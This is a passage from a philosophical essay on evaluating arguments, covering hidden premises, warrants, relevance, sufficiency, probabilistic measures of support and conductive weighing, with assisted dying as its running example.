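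An evaluator who chooses the better of several candidate premises is following the principle of charity, which means choosing the most reasonable reading of an argument that its words and context allow. Charity is useful because refuting a weak version of an argument leaves the stronger version unanswered. But if evaluators supply a premise that the arguer would reject, they are judging their own argument instead of the arguer's. People may also be more inventive in repairing arguments for conclusions they like, so an evaluator who has repaired an argument for one side should put the same effort into an argument for the other.

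### A licence instead of a premise

Toulmin thought that the gap between the data an arguer starts from and the claim they arrive at is usually filled by a warrant, which licenses the step between them, rather than by another premise. In one of his examples, which Hitchcock's *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) reproduces, if you find that a child belongs to a certain class, you may take it that the child has had a vaccine. The word "may" expresses permission to draw the conclusion. Pinto, in *Reasons, Warrants and Premisses*, notes that Hitchcock's covering generalizations typically contain no such normative wording. Hitchcock would more naturally say that every child in the class has had the vaccine.

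Hitchcock nevertheless came to agree with Toulmin that in general no premise is missing. He argues that when people work something out for themselves, they are not aware of leaving anything out and have no audience to fill it in. In his view, Gilbert Ryle's example "today is Monday, so tomorrow is Tuesday" is complete as it stands. According to Hitchcock's *Inference claims*, a conclusion follows if an acceptable covering generalization rules out having acceptable premises and an unacceptable conclusion, in both actual and hypothetical cases.

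The appeal to what people are aware of is not very strong, since people can rely on something without thinking about it, as they rely on the floor when they walk across a room. A better reason for believing in licences comes from a puzzle Lewis Carroll published in 1895. If every inference needed its own principle as an extra premise, the inference from the enlarged set of premises would need another principle, and so on forever. People must therefore make some inferences without adding the principle as a premise.

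For someone judging a moral argument, however, it makes little difference whether the principle is a premise or a warrant that licenses the inference. "The law should permit whatever a competent patient requests" is just as contentious in either role, and Hitchcock also requires the generalization to be acceptable. But an evaluator who checks each listed premise for acceptability may miss the warrant, because it is not on the list.

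### Does there have to be a general principle?

Carl Wellman, an American moral philosopher, thought that facts about a case could support a moral conclusion about it directly, without a hidden moral premise or any appeal to other cases. Moral particularists go further and doubt that morality depends on general principles at all. The best known of them, Jonathan Dancy, gives the example of a borrowed book. If you borrowed it from someone, that is normally a reason to return it to them. If you learn that they stole it from a library, the fact that you borrowed it from them is no longer a reason to return it to *them*. Dancy concludes that a fact that is a reason for doing something in one case can be no reason, or even a reason against doing it, in another.

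A defender of principles can answer that the principle was badly worded and should say that people have reason to return things to their rightful owners. Dancy would expect the new principle to have exceptions too, while the defender would expect the corrections to end eventually. It is hard to see how either could prove their view by going through examples.

But particularists can accept a more modest demand. If a nurse says that one dying patient should get help to die and that the patient in the next bed should not, it is fair to ask how the two cases differ. Particularists do not think that two cases could differ only in whether help is right. So the nurse should be able to point to some other difference, even without a principle that covers every patient.

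Particularism is also more plausible for decisions about one patient than for laws, which must describe in general terms patients the legislators have never met. Anyone who concludes that the law should permit doctors to help competent, terminally ill adults is proposing to treat a whole class of people alike. They may have several reasons rather than a single principle, but they should be able to say what about these people justifies the law.

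### Three ways to fill the gap

Here are three premises that would connect the facts about dying patients to the conclusion.

- **The bare conditional:** If the two factual premises are true, then the law should permit doctors to help these patients die.
- **The mercy principle:** If treatment cannot relieve a patient's suffering, the law should permit doctors to end it by helping the patient die.
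- **The balancing principle:** If a competent, informed patient asks for help to die because nothing else will end their suffering, the law should permit doctors to give it, unless permitting it would do greater harm to other people.

An opponent can reject the bare conditional, but can't test it on other cases, because it is about this case only.

Because the mercy principle does not mention a request, it makes the argument's second premise unnecessary. It also covers patients with severe dementia who are suffering but cannot ask for anything. Many supporters of assisted dying would not accept that, so they would have to add that the patient must ask, and explain why asking matters if the purpose is to end suffering. Evidence that relatives press patients into asking does little to weaken the mercy principle as it stands, because the principle does not depend on patients' requests.

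The same evidence is directly relevant to the balancing principle, which has an exception for harm to others. The supporter now has to show that pressure on frail patients, and any later widening of the rules, would not do more harm than the law would prevent. Neither original premise is about this. The supporter also has to explain how to compare one person's unrelieved pain with another's wrongful death. Like the principle that competent adults may decide how they die, the balancing principle covers people who are not terminally ill.

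An evaluator who silently fills in a hidden moral premise partly decides which objections will succeed, so it is better to ask the arguer to state it. Until the premise is stated, the evaluator has no sentence to test for acceptability, even if the whole argument depends on it. If the arguer is unavailable, the evaluator can write down the most plausible candidate, label it as a reconstruction, and check whether a different candidate would change the verdict.

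Opponents of assisted dying also rely on hidden premises. One argument for forbidding it, given earlier, is that no procedure would catch every patient who asks only because they feel like a burden. One premise that would complete this argument is that the law should forbid any practice that leads to some wrongful deaths no procedure can prevent. But some patients refuse life-saving treatment because they feel like a burden, and no procedure catches all of them either. Under this premise, the law should therefore also forbid patients to refuse treatment, which few opponents want. They can narrow the premise to practices in which a doctor supplies the means of death, but then they must again defend the distinction between supplying the means and switching off a ventilator.

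## Relevance and sufficiency

A supporter of assisted dying might point out that "euthanasia" comes from the Greek for "good death". Everyone can accept this premise, but it is irrelevant to what the law should permit. If the supporter instead describes one patient who died in pain that no treatment could relieve, the premise is relevant, but one case is hardly enough to justify changing the law for a whole country.

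A relevant premise gives the conclusion some support or counts against it, and sufficient premises together give enough support to accept it. Adding more premises that give no support does not make an argument sufficient. Relevant premises can also be insufficient. Hitchcock's example is a correlation, which is relevant to the claim that one thing causes another but usually does not establish it.

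The same number of cases can be enough to support one conclusion but not another. Blair points out that an angler who catches a fish on the first cast should not conclude that the lake is full of fish, but touching red-hot coals once is enough to show that they burn.

### How Blair revised the criteria

In 1992 Blair proposed that a premise is relevant if it belongs to a set of premises that justifies the conclusion. Hitchcock tests this proposal on a Stoic argument: if it is day, it is light; it is day; grain is being sold in the market; so it is light. These premises guarantee the conclusion, so the one about grain would count as relevant. The proposal can also exclude a premise that is relevant but insufficient, since such a premise may not belong to any set that justifies the conclusion.

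Hitchcock's own definition avoids both problems. Roughly, a premise is relevant if adding it to some other premises would justify the conclusion, when those others would not justify it alone. The story of one patient's pain passes this test because it could complete a larger argument, but the price of grain does not.

Critics also asked why relevance should be a separate criterion if sufficient premises have to be relevant anyway. Blair responded by giving relevance a smaller role. People who argue intend their premises to bear on the conclusion, so a reader first uses relevance to decide whether a passage contains an argument. If a campaigner pauses to thank the nurses, for example, the thanks are not a premise, so a reader should not count them as a bad one. Relevance becomes a test of quality only when the speaker has clearly offered something as a reason and a reader doubts that it bears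 on the conclusion.

A separate criterion for relevance also seems useful for giving advice. Someone who hears only that their argument is insufficient may add more premises of the same kind, which will not help if those premises are irrelevant.

Blair later divided sufficiency into two kinds. Premises are locally sufficient if they give enough support by themselves, and globally sufficient if the whole case, including its answers to objections, gives enough support. He calls sufficiency, like acceptability, a "placeholder", in this case for whatever standard suits the field, the purpose of the argument and what would follow from accepting its conclusion. Hitchcock agrees, and calls the bare requirement of local sufficiency "a somewhat empty truism" until someone specifies how much support is enough.

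### Measuring support with probabilities

Godden and Zenker (2016), in *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency*, make both criteria more exact. Let C be a conclusion and R the argument's premises taken together. P(C) is how probable someone takes C to be before considering R, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(C | R) is how probable they take it to be given R. Relevance is then a matter of whether R makes a difference:

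- If P(C | R) > P(C), then R supports C.
- If P(C | R) = P(C), then R is irrelevant to C.
- If P(C | R) < P(C), then R counts against C.

Bayes' theorem, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the difference:

P(C | R) = P(C) × P(R | C) / P(R)

Godden and Zenker call the fraction P(R | C) / P(R) the impact of the reason R. It compares how likely R would be if the conclusion C were true with how likely R is overall. A fair coin is no more likely to land heads if C is true, so the result of a toss has an impact of 1 and is irrelevant.

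R is sufficient if it lifts C from below a threshold, t, to that threshold or above it:

P(C | R) ≥ t > P(C)

The condition that t > P(C), where t is the probability the conclusion must reach and P(C) is its probability before the reason is given, prevents an argument from getting credit for a conclusion that was already probable enough. A sufficient reason must therefore be relevant, since it has to raise the probability of C. Its impact, the factor by which it raises that probability, has to be at least t / P(C).

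In a hypothetical case, a doctor wants to know whether a dying patient's request for help is free of family pressure. The doctor starts with a probability of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) that it is, and wants at least 0.8 before taking the request further. A nurse then reports that the patient repeated the request when no relatives were in the building. The doctor thinks the patient would have done this with probability 0.6 if the request was free, and 0.2 if relatives were behind it.

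The premise is therefore three times as likely if the conclusion is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. The premise is relevant because it raises the probability from 0.5, but insufficient because the doctor needed 0.8. Calculating the impact gives the same result. The overall probability of the premise was 0.4, halfway between 0.6 and 0.2, so its impact is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, below the 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 that the doctor needed.

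Next, an old friend says that the patient expressed the same wish years before falling ill. If the doctor thinks this testimony is twice as likely when the request is free as when it is not, the odds rise from 3:1 to 6:1, a probability of about 0.86. The two premises together are sufficient. The friend's evidence alone would have raised the probability only from 0.5 to about 0.67, so neither premise is sufficient on its own.

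The doctor may multiply the ratios only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If the friend had heard the story from the nurse, the doctor would be counting the same evidence twice.

### Weak and doubtful premises

Godden and Zenker warn against using sufficiency to exclude any argument too weak to succeed alone. In their example, someone initially gives a conclusion a probability of 0.17 and needs slightly more than 0.5 to accept it. This person then considers four independent reasons, one after another. Each has a probability of 0.25 if the conclusion is true and 0.15 if it is false. The first reason raises the conclusion's probability to about 0.25, and after three it is still below 0.5, but the fourth raises it to about 0.61. Someone who dismissed each reason in turn as insufficient would still give the conclusion a probability of 0.17.

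An informal logician can reply that the criterion has always applied to premises taken together. That is fair, but people often encounter the arguments on a public question months apart, and they may have forgotten the ones they dismissed by the time they encounter the next.

A similar problem arises for premises that are only fairly credible. Johnson recommends removing unacceptable premises before checking whether the rest are sufficient. Godden and Zenker would instead let a doubtful premise count for less, using a rule named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

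new P(C) = P(C | R) × new P(R) + P(C | not R) × new P(not R)

Suppose the doctor is only 70% sure that the relatives had left when the patient repeated the request. The probability that the request is free would be 0.75 if the nurse is right and, on the numbers above, 0.33 if not. The overall probability is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.33 × 0.3, or about 0.62. The nurse's report still supports the conclusion that the request is free, though less than it would if the doctor were certain the relatives had left. A reader who sorts premises into acceptable and unacceptable before looking at the inference would miss this partial support.

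### What the probability of a moral conclusion could mean

Whether relatives pressed a patient is a question of fact. It is harder to say what a probability of 0.75 means when the claim is that the law should permit doctors to help patients die. Frank Ramsey, who helped found the modern theory of subjective probability, explained partial belief by the odds at which a person would bet, but nobody could settle a bet about what the law should permit.

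Godden and Zenker suggest that probabilities in arguments measure how ready people are to retract a claim, and that rough phrases such as "more likely than not" can often replace numbers. A legislator who gives a claim a probability of 0.95 can hardly imagine changing their mind, while one who gives it 0.6 might do so after a good speech. This interpretation makes sense for moral claims, but people may also be unwilling to retract a claim because they are stubborn. To judge an argument, we need to know how ready people *should* be to retract its conclusion. Someone who believes in moral truths can avoid this problem by treating the number as their confidence that the claim is true, but they then have no way to check the number.

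The formula also requires strange estimates. People would have to estimate how probable it is that some patients suffer beyond relief if the law should permit assisted dying, and how probable it is if the law should not. Most people have no opinion about this, because the medical facts do not depend on what the law ought to be. They could instead ask how much the premise changes their confidence in the conclusion and calculate the ratio from that. But the ratio would then only record their judgment of the premise's strength, so they could not use it to defend that judgment.

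If palliative specialists are already certain that some patients suffer beyond relief, P(R) is 1, so the premise has an impact of 1 and counts as irrelevant for them, even if it is their main reason for supporting the law. Philosophers of science call this difficulty the problem of old evidence. The usual response is to ask what the specialists would think if they did not already know the premise was true, which is hard to answer after decades of treating such patients.

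It would be a mistake to treat a calculated probability of a moral conclusion as precise. The model is more useful for its general lessons, such as that weak reasons can add up, that repeating a reason should not add support, and that how confident someone is after hearing an argument depends on how confident they were before.

### Who sets the threshold

Courts have official thresholds for sufficient proof. Blair quotes the philosopher G. C. Goddu, who says that a civil claim needs a probability above 50% and that most judges take proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial to mean above 80%. Goddu attributes the difference to criminal penalties being much heavier, so we demand more assurance before imposing them.

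A short calculation shows how the stakes can fix a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the law should permit assisted dying. Let *a* be how bad it would be to permit it wrongly, and *b* how bad it would be to forbid it wrongly. The expected cost of permitting it is (1 − *p*) × *a*, and the expected cost of forbidding it is *p* × *b*. Permitting it is therefore no worse than forbidding it when

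*p* ≥ *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A legislator who thinks that permitting it wrongly would be four times as bad as forbidding it wrongly has a threshold of 0.8. One who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad has a threshold of 0.5. If both put *p* at 0.75, the first should vote against the law and the second should vote for it, although they agree about how strong the arguments are.

The first legislator needs a probability of only a little over 0.2 that the law should forbid the practice to vote for a ban. Godden and Zenker allow thresholds below 0.5 in cases like this, where ignoring a claim that is probably false would be dangerous.

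Legislators have to set *a* and *b* themselves, because no court does it for a parliament. They should also avoid counting the same consideration twice. A legislator who has already lowered *p* because of the danger to frail patients needs a further reason to raise *a* on account of the same danger.

### Kock's case against sufficiency

The rhetoric scholar Christian Kock argues in the journal *Cogency* (2009) and in *Deliberative Rhetoric* (2017) that sufficiency is the wrong standard for any argument about what to do.

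One of his examples is a couple, Dick and Jane, looking at an armchair for sale. They agree that it is comfortable and ugly. Dick wants to buy it because he cares so much about comfort, but Jane will not have anything so ugly in the house. Neither of them is wrong about the chair, which will still be both comfortable and ugly whether or not they buy it.

The reasons on the losing side still count, just as a promise still counts when the need to rescue someone outweighs it. Kock contrasts this with a dispute about stomach ulcers. Doctors had ruled out bacteria because they believed none could survive in stomach acid, but that reason lost all its force once researchers found some that could.

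Kock's most general objection is that "sufficient" has no useful meaning here. In mathematics, a condition is sufficient for a result if the result necessarily follows from it. If informal logicians mean this, they are asking for deductive validity, which they claim to have given up. Kock finds any other meaning they might intend "fuzzy and idiosyncratic".

He also objects that sufficiency is all or nothing. A traveller, for example, either has sufficient time to catch a plane or does not. But advantages and drawbacks vary in size, and a listener may gradually give one of them more weight.

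A further problem is that there are usually good arguments on both sides. In *Norms of Legitimate Dissensus*, Kock maintains that reasonable people who argue reasonably can keep disagreeing about what to do. If a sufficient argument must settle the question, neither side has one, but it would be odd to conclude that all their arguments are bad.

This rests on the claim that values are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common unit of measurement. A war to depose a tyrant would remove the tyrant and would also kill people, and Kock points out that neither fact cancels the other. Individuals still have to weigh such things and can do so by their own values, but he thinks no method could do it for everyone. He adds that if one could, people would have nothing left to choose.

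Kock would therefore ask whether arguments about what to do are accurate, relevant and weighty. Dick can show Jane that the chair is comfortable and that comfort matters in a chair, but each of them has to judge for themselves how much it matters.

### Blair's replies

Blair answered Kock in a chapter of *Rigour and Reason* (2020), a collection he edited with Christopher Tindale. He says that by "sufficient" he and Johnson meant something weaker than validity. Acceptable premises are sufficient when it would be unreasonable to reject the conclusion or to insist on more evidence, even though the conclusion could turn out to be false. For example, a jury may have sufficient evidence to convict, and a hiring committee may have sufficient evidence to choose a candidate if its members independently agree that the candidate is clearly the best by criteria they all accept.

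This answers the objection that "sufficient" has no clear meaning unless it means "valid", and Kock's related complaint that practical arguments never amount to proof. *What Makes Reasons Sufficient?* (Schroeder 2010) offers another clear meaning, on which reasons are sufficient when they are at least as weighty as the reasons for the alternatives. Schroeder applies this to both belief and action. The hiring committee is a convenient example, however, because its members had agreed on the criteria in advance, whereas people who disagree about assisted dying have not.

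Blair replies to the objection that sufficiency is all or nothing by saying that sufficiency is a vague concept. A guest may say that there is about enough water in the whisky, and a couple may have more or less enough income for a mortgage. A simpler answer is that an all-or-nothing threshold can apply to something that comes in degrees, as a pass mark applies to exam scores. The doctor's evidence rose from 0.75 to 0.86, crossing the threshold of 0.8. Kock does have a point against anyone who reports only whether an argument passed, since that doesn't distinguish a narrow failure from a hopeless one.

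In 2013 Blair held that two opposing arguments could not both be sufficient, because nobody is entitled to accept a claim while a cogent argument against it is unrefuted. He now thinks this conceded too much. He says people who cannot agree whether to do something may still have sufficient grounds to agree that a certain consideration is a good reason for doing it. For example, legislators could all accept that unrelieved suffering is a good reason to permit assisted dying and that pressure on frail patients is a good reason to forbid it.

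Kauffeld (2009), in *Commentary on Christian Kock's "Arguing for Different Kinds of Speech Acts"*, similarly suggests that people who make a proposal commit themselves to showing that it merits serious consideration. Both suggestions are sensible, but they replace the disputed conclusion with an easier one, and legislators who agree on the easier one still don't know how to vote.

At the end of the chapter, Blair replies differently, saying that opposing arguments can both be sufficient because sufficient support is defeasible. This works for local sufficiency, since each argument might give enough support if it were the only one. But someone who has heard both must weigh each against the other. If both were still sufficient, Blair's definition would make it unreasonable to reject the law and unreasonable to reject forbidding it, leaving no reasonable position. His 2013 view seems better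 if sufficiency covers the whole case. Schroeder's definition avoids this problem because, if the reasons on each side are equally weighty, both sets are sufficient and a person may reasonably take either side.

Blair agrees with Kock that sufficiency does not apply in the armchair example. He thinks no other standard applies either, because arguments cannot resolve differences of taste. That goes too far, because Dick's argument is inaccurate if the armchair has a broken spring, whatever his tastes. Blair leaves open whether every disagreement about what to do involves taste.

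Kock's armchair example shows that two people can agree on all the facts and reasonably choose differently, but it is a poor model for many moral disputes. Jane need not think that Dick is making a mistake, whereas opponents of assisted dying commonly think that its supporters are, and the decision affects patients who have no part in the argument. Kock himself accepts that arguing about what is true and arguing about what to choose cannot always be separated.

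Finally, Blair says that sufficiency leaves people free to choose, since they can still reject a conclusion that has not been proved. But on his definition it would be unreasonable to reject it, and Kock was talking about a choice between options that are both reasonable, so this objection still stands. The objection about incommensurable values also stands, at least against anyone who expects a single verdict for everybody. Schroeder's test requires comparing weights, and if people can do this only by their own values, they may get different results.

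### Reasonable to hold, or binding on everyone

An argument may give enough support to make its conclusion reasonable to hold, or enough to oblige everyone to hold it. It meets the weaker standard if someone who has good grounds for the premises, and has considered the main objections, could accept the conclusion without making a mistake. It meets the stronger standard if anyone who understood the argument and had the same evidence would be making a mistake by rejecting the conclusion.

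In *The Difference between the Rhetorical and the Philosophical Concepts of Argumentation*, Kock attributes the stronger standard to philosophers, who assume that any reasonable person has to follow a good argument. Blair's definition of sufficiency sets the same standard. Godden and Zenker report that informal logicians usually treat the criteria as permitting someone to accept a conclusion, which is closer to the weaker standard.

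Godden and Zenker think that good arguments can create obligations. A doctor who starts at odds of 1 to 1 and accepts ratios of 3 and 2 must end at a probability of 0.86 to be consistent. But this obligation applies only to people with the same starting point. A more suspicious colleague might start at odds of 1 to 4 that the request is free. Accepting both ratios would bring the colleague to odds of 6 to 4, a probability of 0.6, which is still short of 0.8. Neither doctor has broken a rule, and enough further evidence about the patient would probably bring them together. Two people who start far apart on a moral question may have no such evidence to look for.

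The original argument about assisted dying does not meet even the weaker standard. Its two premises are relevant, but they provide no moral principle and mention only the patients who want help. The supporter could add the balancing principle, which permits help unless it would do greater harm to others, and good evidence that safeguards identify nearly every patient whom relatives have pressured. Someone who has thought about the objections could then reasonably conclude that the law should permit the practice.

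An opponent could accept all of this evidence and still give more weight to the few wrongful deaths that would remain. Unless the supporter can show that this weighting is a mistake, the opponent does not have to agree. Likewise, good evidence that safeguards miss many such patients could make it reasonable to conclude that the law should forbid the practice, but someone who gives more weight to the patients left in pain would not have to accept that conclusion.

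The weaker standard still excludes many arguments, such as a supporter's appeal to a popular actor's opinion, or an opponent's insistence that treatment can relieve all pain after specialists have documented cases where it did not. Some moral conclusions also seem to meet the stronger standard. If a patient wants to live, the law should not permit a doctor to kill them because their relatives are tired of visiting, and it is hard to see how a reasonable person could deny this. Kock's claim that reasons are never sufficient in arguments about what to do is therefore too sweeping.

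A legislator may think the case for assisted dying meets only the weaker standard and still vote for it, since a parliament must either change the law or keep it. But that legislator has no grounds for calling colleagues unreasonable merely because they heard the same case and voted no.

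## Weighing reasons for and against

Legislators who agree on the reasons for and against assisted dying still have to decide which side is stronger. In *Challenge and Response* (1971), Carl Wellman introduced the term "conduction", from the Latin for bringing together, for a kind of reasoning that includes such decisions. He devised it for ethics because he thought deduction and induction did not cover all the ways people justify judgments about what someone ought to do.

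Arguments that apply criteria or weigh pros and cons are common. Hitchcock (2013), in *Appeals to Considerations*, reports that they made up 28% of the arguments he sampled from scholarly books and 49% of those from radio phone-ins.

### Wellman's definition and his three patterns

Wellman defined conduction as reasoning that meets four conditions:

1. The conclusion is about an individual case.
2. The premises support the conclusion without being conclusive.
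3. The premises are about the same case.
4. The reasoning does not appeal to other cases.

He also described three patterns of argument, and *Arguments that take Counterconsiderations into Account* (van Laar, 2014) repeats his example of each. In the first, the arguer gives one reason, such as that you should help a man because he has been kind to you. In the second, the arguer gives several reasons, such as that you should take your son to a film because you promised, the film is good and you have nothing better to do. In the third, the arguer gives reasons on both sides, such as that although your lawn needs cutting, you should take your son to the film because it is ideal for children and will be gone tomorrow.

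The definition is awkward for laws, which cover many cases. In *A critical examination and development of Wellman's theory of conductive argument* (Blair and Hample, 2011), Blair finds it unsatisfactory, as does Hample in a commentary. Hample points out that an "individual case" could be one pet ferret or a nation's last hundred years of warfare. Blair notes that Wellman later gave conductive arguments for social policies, such as allowing civil disobedience. But if we drop the conditions about individual cases, the definition covers nearly every defeasible argument that does not use an analogy.

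Blair therefore keeps the name "conductive argument" for the third pattern, which has a form of its own. If C is the conclusion, the form is:

- The pros support C.
- The cons support not-C.
- The pros outweigh the cons.
- Therefore, other things being equal, C.

Someone who weighs reasons for and against a conclusion accepts that the cons are true and count against the conclusion, but still holds it. In most models of debate, by contrast, someone who accepts an objection has to withdraw either the claim or the argument under attack.

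### Is "the pros outweigh the cons" a premise?

The philosopher Hans Hansen thinks that it is. He calls it the on-balance premise, and on his account the argument for assisted dying would have two steps:

1. Some patients suffer in ways treatment cannot relieve, and ask for help to die.
2. These reasons outweigh the danger that relatives will press some patients into asking.
3. So the law should permit doctors to help, even though relatives may press some patients into asking.
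4. So the law should permit doctors to help.

Possin (2016), in *Conductive Arguments*, objects that Hansen's premise starts the regress in Lewis Carroll's puzzle, since a critic can then demand another premise that the enlarged set of reasons is strong enough. Hansen replied that his premise is a particular claim about one argument, whereas a rule of inference is general. Possin answers that the premise that starts the regress in Carroll's story is also particular, since it is about the sides of one triangle.

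Hansen also defended the premise by arguing that "even though" marks whatever follows it as the weaker consideration. Yun Xie criticises this analysis in the collection edited by Blair and Tindale. In "I agree to take a walk even though I am tired", being tired is a reason against walking, but agreeing to walk is a decision, not a reason, so the sentence does not compare two reasons. Xie thinks Hansen could better defend the premise by arguing that someone who asserts a claim while admitting a reason to doubt it implies that they have a good reason for it. To remove the doubt, that reason must be stronger than the one that raised it.

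Possin seems right that the bare statement "the pros outweigh the cons" does little to convince anyone who doubts the conclusion, because they will doubt the statement too. A more specific comparison can be more convincing. A reviewer of his article suggested a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a rescuer can save either White's life or Grey's leg. The rescuer should save White's life, because White would lose more by dying than Grey would by losing a leg. Possin replies that this is an ordinary argument with a hidden principle, that one ought to cause the lesser loss. Either way, the comparison gives a critic a reason why one side is weightier, and an evaluator can ask for such a reason from anyone who only asserts that it is.

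Possin also objects that pros can outweigh cons and still be weak. If the pros make a claim 20% probable and the cons make its denial 10% probable, nobody should believe the claim. This is a good objection when people can suspend judgment, but it is less serious when they have to choose between two options, since a slightly better option is still better.

### Do the cons belong to the argument?

Wellman counted anything for or against the conclusion as a premise. This use of the word is odd because premises normally support a conclusion. Blair avoids it by dividing the reasoning into three arguments: one for the conclusion, one against it, and one that compares the first two.

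Van Laar treats a con as a criticism from a real or imagined opponent. An arguer can deny that the criticism is true, deny that it is relevant, or grant both but deny that it defeats the conclusion. The third response produces a conductive argument. Paglieri (2013) reports in *Critical Review of Conductive Argument* that Govier resists modelling these arguments as dialogues. She thinks it encourages us to assign the pros to one person and the cons to another, when the appeal of these arguments is that one person considers both.

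Possin would leave the reasons against a conclusion out of the argument for it. If every reason, objection and reply were part of one conductive argument, Mill would have given only one argument in *On Liberty*, which Possin finds absurd. He compares this material to a position paper, which states a view, argues for it, answers criticisms and examines the alternatives.

An evaluator's main task is to check the cons as carefully as the pros. Hitchcock notes that Govier's published procedure for evaluating these arguments does not include checking whether the cons an arguer admits are true. Suppose a supporter of assisted dying concedes that relatives pressure one in five patients into requesting it, and the only evidence is a newspaper column. The concession makes the supporter look fair, but any weighing that relies on it is unreliable.

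### Does each reason count?

Hitchcock proposed a test, which Blair endorses, for whether a reason supports a conclusion at all. The test is to look for a parallel argument that gives the same kind of reason but whose conclusion does not follow. If such an argument exists, the original inference fails, unless the parallel case has some further feature that makes it irrelevant.

In Blair's illustration, Professor Johnson has promised to support Carla's application to graduate school, so, other things being equal, he should support it. A critic objects that John promised his kidnappers he would publicly support their cause if they released him, and it does not follow that he should. But John made his promise under duress, and such promises are not binding. As long as nobody threatened Professor Johnson, John's case is not a counterexample to the inference.

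A counterexample must be a case where the reason has no force, not just one where other reasons outweigh it. For example, closing every intensive-care ward would save money, but few people would conclude that we should close them. This shows that saving money counts for far less here than the lives lost, not that it never counts.

A supporter of assisted dying might argue that because a dying patient is competent and informed and asks for help to die, the law should, other things being equal, permit it. An opponent might compare this patient to a healthy man of twenty who asks for the same help after his partner leaves him. He is also competent and informed, yet many people would say that his request gives a doctor no reason at all to help him die. The supporter can reply that the man's wish will probably pass, which makes his case irrelevant to patients who have weeks to live. This reply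 will not satisfy an opponent who thinks that no request to die ever gives a doctor a reason to help. The test cannot settle that dispute because it relies on people agreeing about the parallel case.

The test is also easy to pass. Hitchcock says relevant counterexamples will be hard to find, because most parallel cases differ in some way that disqualifies them. Weak reasons therefore pass as well as strong ones, and one still has to judge how much each reason weighs.

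### Do the pros outweigh the cons?

Wellman thought that we can generally judge such arguments only by "thinking them through and feeling their logical force". He compared this to judging how heavy objects are without a scale. He thought someone who is unsure can only think the argument through again, a check he admitted was "notoriously unreliable". But he also wanted people to expose their arguments to criticism from others. W. D. Ross held a similar view and compared judging whether an act is right to judging whether a work of art is beautiful.

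Hitchcock complained that Wellman's advice was unhelpful because it leaves the verdict to a private mental process that may differ from person to person. As his armchair example showed, Kock thinks such differences are unavoidable.

Govier tries to give more guidance in her textbook, using an argument for legalising voluntary euthanasia. The pros are that responsible adults should be able to choose whether to live or die, and that the law would save many patients from unbearable pain, cut social costs, and spare relatives the agony of watching. The cons are the danger of abuse and the chance that somebody will find a cure. Govier judges the strength of a reason by how many exceptions it has. "Other things being equal, whatever cuts social costs should be legal" has many, such as cuts that are cruel or that violate people's rights, so she rates it as a comparatively weak reason. She rates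 the relief of unbearable pain as comparatively strong.

Robert Pinto pointed out that this method cannot tell us whether avoiding cruelty matters more than saving money, because we must already have judged that to decide whether cruelty is an exception to the principle about costs. He suggests that a consideration's weight depends on how important the feature is and how much of it is present. Pain is important, for example, but a mild headache involves only a little of it. He would also ask how risky it is to rely on the consideration. He does not expect precise numbers, and thinks it is usually enough to say whether we prefer one thing to another "just a bit", "a fair amount" or "to a great extent".

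Blair doubts that one method could suit every subject, but lists some features that good weighing generally has:

- It takes into account all the relevant kinds of consideration, including what one gives up by choosing this option.
- The person weighing understands these considerations well.
- Each kind of consideration gets a weight appropriate to the circumstances. For example, avoiding a risk of grievous harm to many people matters more than a minor obligation to one.
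- Each particular instance also gets an appropriate weight.
- There is no third option, and no better way to frame the choice.
- The final judgment reflects both how important each kind of consideration is and how much of it is present.
- The person avoids common errors, such as picking out only the considerations that come to mind first.

The items about appropriate weights restate the problem, since people who disagree about assisted dying disagree about which weights are appropriate. But most of the other items are useful even to people who disagree about the weights. For example, a legislator who never considered pressure on patients has weighed the reasons badly, however much weight that pressure deserves.

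The first item applies to pros as well as cons. Govier tells evaluators to look for cons the arguer missed, but not for missing pros, because she thinks a critic's job is to find faults, not to improve the argument. Paglieri's counterexample is a proposal to hire Mary as a receptionist because she is friendly, even though she has a slight accent. A critic might say that friendliness alone would not outweigh the accent, and that the employer should hire her mainly because she is reliable and efficient. This criticism is fair, though it strengthens the case for hiring her.

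### Changing the proposal

Blair's point about third options matters particularly for laws. Hitchcock says people would ordinarily treat the danger of abuse as a reason to add conditions to a law on voluntary euthanasia, rather than weigh it against the law's benefits. The Oregon Death with Dignity Act requires a second doctor to confirm the first doctor's findings and the patient to repeat the request after a minimum interval, and it lets the patient withdraw the request.

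He takes an example from Fred Kauffeld's study of the 1787 and 1788 debates over ratifying the United States Constitution. Opponents objected that it gave the national government dangerous powers. Supporters replied that its merits outweighed its defects, but this did not persuade the opponents. The supporters who wrote as "Publius" then asked whether each power was necessary and, if so, whether the Constitution contained adequate safeguards against its abuse, which were questions both sides could argue about.

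Even with safeguards, the reasons for and against assisted dying must still be weighed. A two-week waiting period may reveal that relatives prompted a patient's request, but it also prolongs other patients' pain, and some will die before it ends. Safeguards also would not satisfy an opponent who thinks that helping a patient die betrays a doctor's role, because a doctor who follows every rule still helps the patient die.

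### Adler's and Possin's doubts

The philosopher Jonathan Adler argued that conductive arguments cannot exist. *Are conductive arguments really not possible?* (Blair, 2013) sets out the two claims that Adler finds incompatible. One is that the arguer reaches the conclusion without nullifying the cons. The other is that the arguer accepts the conclusion as true, and so believes it outright and can use it without mentioning the premises again. In Adler's view, you can conclude that you ought to take your son to the film only if the state of the lawn no longer counts against it.

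Blair replies that Adler has misread the word "non-conclusive" in the definition. The word can describe either the support for a conclusion or the way somebody holds it. People often believe a conclusion outright on evidence that does not entail it, as when somebody believes a forecast of dry weather and leaves the umbrella at home.

Another reason to think Adler's two claims are compatible is that a con can count against an action without leaving any doubt about whether to do it. For example, a promise to meet a friend at a café still counts against stopping to save a child from a fire, even though the need to save the child clearly outweighs it.

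Possin argues that conduction is not a distinct kind of argument. He recognises only deductive arguments, which aim to guarantee their conclusions, and inductive ones, which aim to make them probable, and he puts conductive arguments in the second group. If we draw 1,000 marbles from a jar and 900 are red, we predict that the next will be red, even though 100 were not. This is a textbook induction, yet it has a pro and a con. Possin adds that recognising a third kind of argument doesn't help anyone decide whether the pros outweigh the cons, since Govier herself says that this takes good judgment, "which you have to supply for yourself".

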